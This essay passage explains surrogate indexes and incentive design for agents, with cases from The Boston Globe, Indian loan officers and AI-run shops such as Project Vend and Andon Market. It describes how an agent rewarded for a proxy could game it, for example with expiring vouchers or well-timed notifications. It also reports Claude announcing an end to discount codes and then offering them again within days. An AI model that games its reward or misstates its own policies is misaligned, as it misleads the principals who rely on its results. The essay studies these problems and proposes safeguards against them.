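Suppose customers who bought again within a month brought in $90 over a year, while other customers brought in $10. In a randomized test, a welcome email raises the share who buy again from 40% to 50%. The average index rises from $42 to $50, so after one month the shop can estimate that the email is worth $8 per customer.

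The method needs a fair comparison between the two groups and two further assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that the email affects the long-run outcome only through the early signs. If two people have the same signs and background, knowing which of them got the email doesn't help predict what they will spend. *Comparability* means that the signs predict the outcome as well in the experiment as they did in the older records.

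An agent rewarded for a high index has a reason to break these assumptions. It could give new customers a voucher that expires after a month. If 90% then bought again, the index would rise to $82, but many of the extra purchases would be made only to use the voucher. Athey and colleagues give a similar example in which clicks on informative ads predict purchases, but a clickbait ad attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. They suggest combining several measures, such as clicks and time spent on the website. This makes the index harder to inflate, although an agent that searches hard enough might learn to raise them all.

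Selection can also make the index less comparable across groups of customers, even when nobody is trying to raise it. If the customers in the older records joined at full price, a second purchase was a sign of real interest. But deal-seekers might buy twice while the discount lasts and then leave.

The index did well in a test on a California job-training program. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned welfare recipients in Riverside to the program and followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-run results and tried to recover them using records from three other places. The program had raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. With a year and a half of data, the index gave an estimate of 6.1, while assuming that the effect so far would last gave 11.7. But with only three months of data, the index gave 1.1, which was much less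 accurate than the simpler method's 4.9.

How far a firm can trust early signs also depends on what it is changing. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The participants largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction over time. At Netflix, for example, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the participants considered reversals more likely for changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and prices, which are one of an agent's main ways of influencing who joins.

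Facebook weakened the quality filters in its ranking system for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active.

One participant at the workshop described how a team can make a good predictor unreliable by optimizing for it. If activity after 7 days has predicted activity after 60, the team can raise 7-day activity by sending notifications every 7 days, which may not raise 60-day activity. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a firm still needs some long-term experiments, if only to check its predictions.

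### Discounts at The Boston Globe

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used a surrogate index to decide which of The Boston Globe's digital subscribers should get a discount. In August 2018, the newspaper gave 806 of about 45,000 sampled subscribers an eight-week discount, from $6.93 to $4.99 a week. It chose them by lottery, with better odds for people who seemed likely to cancel. The researchers then predicted each subscriber's revenue over three years from what the person had paid and read in the first six months.

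They used these predictions to find the best rule for choosing recipients. That rule would have given the discount to 21% of subscribers and raised revenue by an estimated $40 per subscriber over three years, with an uncertainty range of $10 to $75.

The second experiment, in July 2019, covered about 95,000 subscribers and six treatments: a thank-you email, a $20 gift card and four discounts. The best rule gave almost nobody the gift card or the deeper discounts. It gave 23% of subscribers nothing, sent 25% only the email, and gave most of the others about a dollar off per week for four or eight weeks. Revenue falls with every dollar the newspaper gives away, so an agent rewarded for revenue has more reason to choose the smaller discounts than one rewarded only for keeping subscribers. The researchers estimated the gain across the two experiments at $4–5 million over three years.

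Those three-year figures are predictions, but the researchers checked the method against 18 months of actual revenue from the first experiment. A rule based on six months of early signs earned $8 less per subscriber than one based on the full 18 months, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Rules that aimed directly at revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat offering no discounts. Neither did the index when it used only one month of early signs, probably because the discount was still running.

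Choosing whom to target is easier than measuring how much each person gains. If the index predicts that a discount will raise revenue from a person by $50 and the true increase is $10, the newspaper still makes the right choice. The newspaper chooses wrongly only when the index favors the wrong treatment, for example by predicting a gain where there will be a loss.

Everyone in these experiments was already a subscriber, so the discounts couldn't bring in a worse group of new customers. Yang and colleagues point out that an offer could still make the index inaccurate. Some sections of the newspaper might normally attract only dedicated readers, who rarely cancel. If an offer led less dedicated subscribers to read those sections, the index would overestimate how long they would stay.

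### Penalties and delays for loan officers

The American loan officers in Agarwal and Ben-David's study earned a bonus that did not depend on repayment. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015), an Indian experiment cited in that study, tested the effect of tying pay to repayment. Experienced loan officers judged real applications for small-business loans. A lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which loans had gone bad and could pay the officers immediately.

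Under the basic scheme, officers earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 for rejecting an application. They approved 71% of applications. Adding a bonus for every approval raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points and lowered the profit per loan. Another scheme rewarded officers for good loans and penalized them for bad ones. Their approval rate for bad loans fell by 11 percentage points, but their overall approval rate fell only slightly. Profit per approved loan rose by about $150–175, or roughly 3% of the typical loan.

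Officers with the volume bonus also gave applicants better risk ratings, although their pay didn't depend on the ratings. A bank that used these ratings to monitor its lending could have concluded that its borrowers were getting safer.

The researchers paid some officers 90 days later to see how delay affects effort. They measured effort by how many extra sections of an application officers bought, at 3 rupees each. With the penalty scheme and immediate pay, officers bought about 1.2 more sections than under the basic scheme. When the same pay came 90 days later, they bought about 0.5 fewer. The delay may also have reduced the harm from the volume bonus, since officers approved about as many loans but the loans were more profitable. Delay seems to weaken both good and bad incentives.

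A real bank has to wait to see which loans go bad, so it must balance the greater accuracy of a delayed reward against its weaker effect. Software doesn't need prompt payment, but a training method that gives less weight to later rewards could weaken them in much the same way.

Cole and colleagues also gave some officers 200 rupees at the start, more than a typical officer's hourly wage, which they could lose by approving bad loans. This made little difference to effort or profit. All the officers judged applications that someone else had collected, so the experiment doesn't show how penalties would change where an agent looks for customers.

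### Scoring the agent on a fixed population

Penalties for bad matches don't help people whom the agent drives away to improve an average. A principal can instead score the agent on a list of people drawn up before it acts:

fixed-population score = Σ y_i ÷ M

where M is the number of people on the list and y_i is person i's result, whether or not the agent still serves that person.

At the tutoring company, the list would include all 100 original pupils. If the 40 weaker pupils leave, they lose the 15 marks that tutoring added and get 35 each. The list's average then falls from 68 to 62, so the manager no longer gains by cancelling the evening sessions.

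For the shop, the list has to cover everyone who might see the offer, because the agent's choice affects who becomes a customer. If 10,000 people might see it, offer A is worth 72 cents per person on the list, B 6 cents and C 76 cents, so the agent would choose C. Yang and colleagues similarly counted everyone the newspaper had chosen for a treatment, whether or not they opened the email or claimed the discount.

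An easier version for a system that makes predictions is to score it on a fixed set of test cases. If each group always counts for half of the score, the model that was right 90% of the time for one group and 80% for the other stays at 85% even when most of the second group leaves. This removes the reward for driving that group out but adds no penalty for doing so.

The main difficulty in following real people is finding out what happened to those who left. The tutoring company would need exam results for pupils it no longer teaches, and the score would be too high if mostly the successful ones replied. A lender would have no repayment records for applicants it would normally reject, unless it accepted a few of them at random. If the principal also wants a comparison group, it has to withhold a possibly better service from some people, often for months.

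A fixed list also leaves people out. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments include too many very active users and can miss people who don't visit during the test, while new users keep changing the population. A list of last month's customers would have similar gaps, and the agent would earn nothing for attracting good new ones. The principal could draw the list from an outside source, such as all the pupils in a school district, and renew it on a schedule that the agent can't influence. The principal should also keep the names secret so that the agent can't give those people special treatment.

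Some problems would remain even with a perfect list. A hospital would still get credit for patients who would have recovered anyway, unless the score also subtracted the results expected without treatment. A recommender could still raise its score by making the people on the list more predictable. Context swapping is a separate attempt to address that problem.

### An AI shopkeeper and its discounts

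If a principal can't write a good enough reward, it can limit what the agent may offer. A shop could rule out offer B by capping its opening discount, but the agent would still look for the offer within the cap that drew the most sign-ups. A badly chosen limit can also do little good, like the 40% cap on interest rates that left the lender with only risky borrowers.

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, shows how hard it can be for an AI agent to keep to its own limits. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let the model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a checkout screen. They instructed Claude to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers.

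The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into handing out discount codes and free products. After one employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all of its customers, Claude announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and did not take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15.

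Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) describes what happened with newer models and more controls. The shopkeeper could now always see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before ordering. It had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second AI agent acted as its "CEO", setting targets and approving financial decisions.

| After the CEO arrived | Change |
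|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Items given away | Halved |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The CEO rejected more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Even so, the shop's results improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Anthropic thinks the required research was among the most useful changes and that the CEO may have made things worse. The CEO ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and employees grew tired of asking for deals, the results don't show how much each control helped.

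Project Vend shows weak pricing discipline but not a trained reward selecting customers. Nobody had trained the models to run a shop or rewarded them for its sales, and most of the customers already worked for Anthropic. The company suspects the models gave in so easily because their general training had taught them to be helpful.

The experience is still relevant to setting limits, because refunds and credits partly replaced the discounts, much as delays replaced refusals in the simulated hospital. An owner could set a single weekly budget for everything the agent gives away. The payment system could also reject any sale below cost, even if a customer had persuaded both the shopkeeper and its supervisor to allow it.

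### AI agents with a lease and a budget

In 2026, Andon Labs gave AI agents much more authority. It opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired employees, but it made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes seemingly random stock in April, with many candles and no price tags. By September, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

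A café in Stockholm had a better start. Andon Labs gave an agent named Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over operations, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported strong early trade in May. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent in each of the company's businesses directs others that handle purchasing, deliveries and customer messages. An owner could therefore set different limits for the agent that buys stock and the one that talks to customers.

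People still checked at least one important decision. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and humans reviewed and carried out the decision. An owner could likewise let the agent propose a deep discount but require a person to approve it. The reviewer would need to know who was likely to accept the offer and what they would cost, since a forecast of sign-ups would make offer B look best.

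These businesses mainly test whether an agent can run a shop at all, and if a shop has no customers, nobody can observe which customers the agent selects. To test selection, an owner could open several similar shops, reward some agents for sign-ups and the others for the year's profit, and compare what their new customers were worth a year later.
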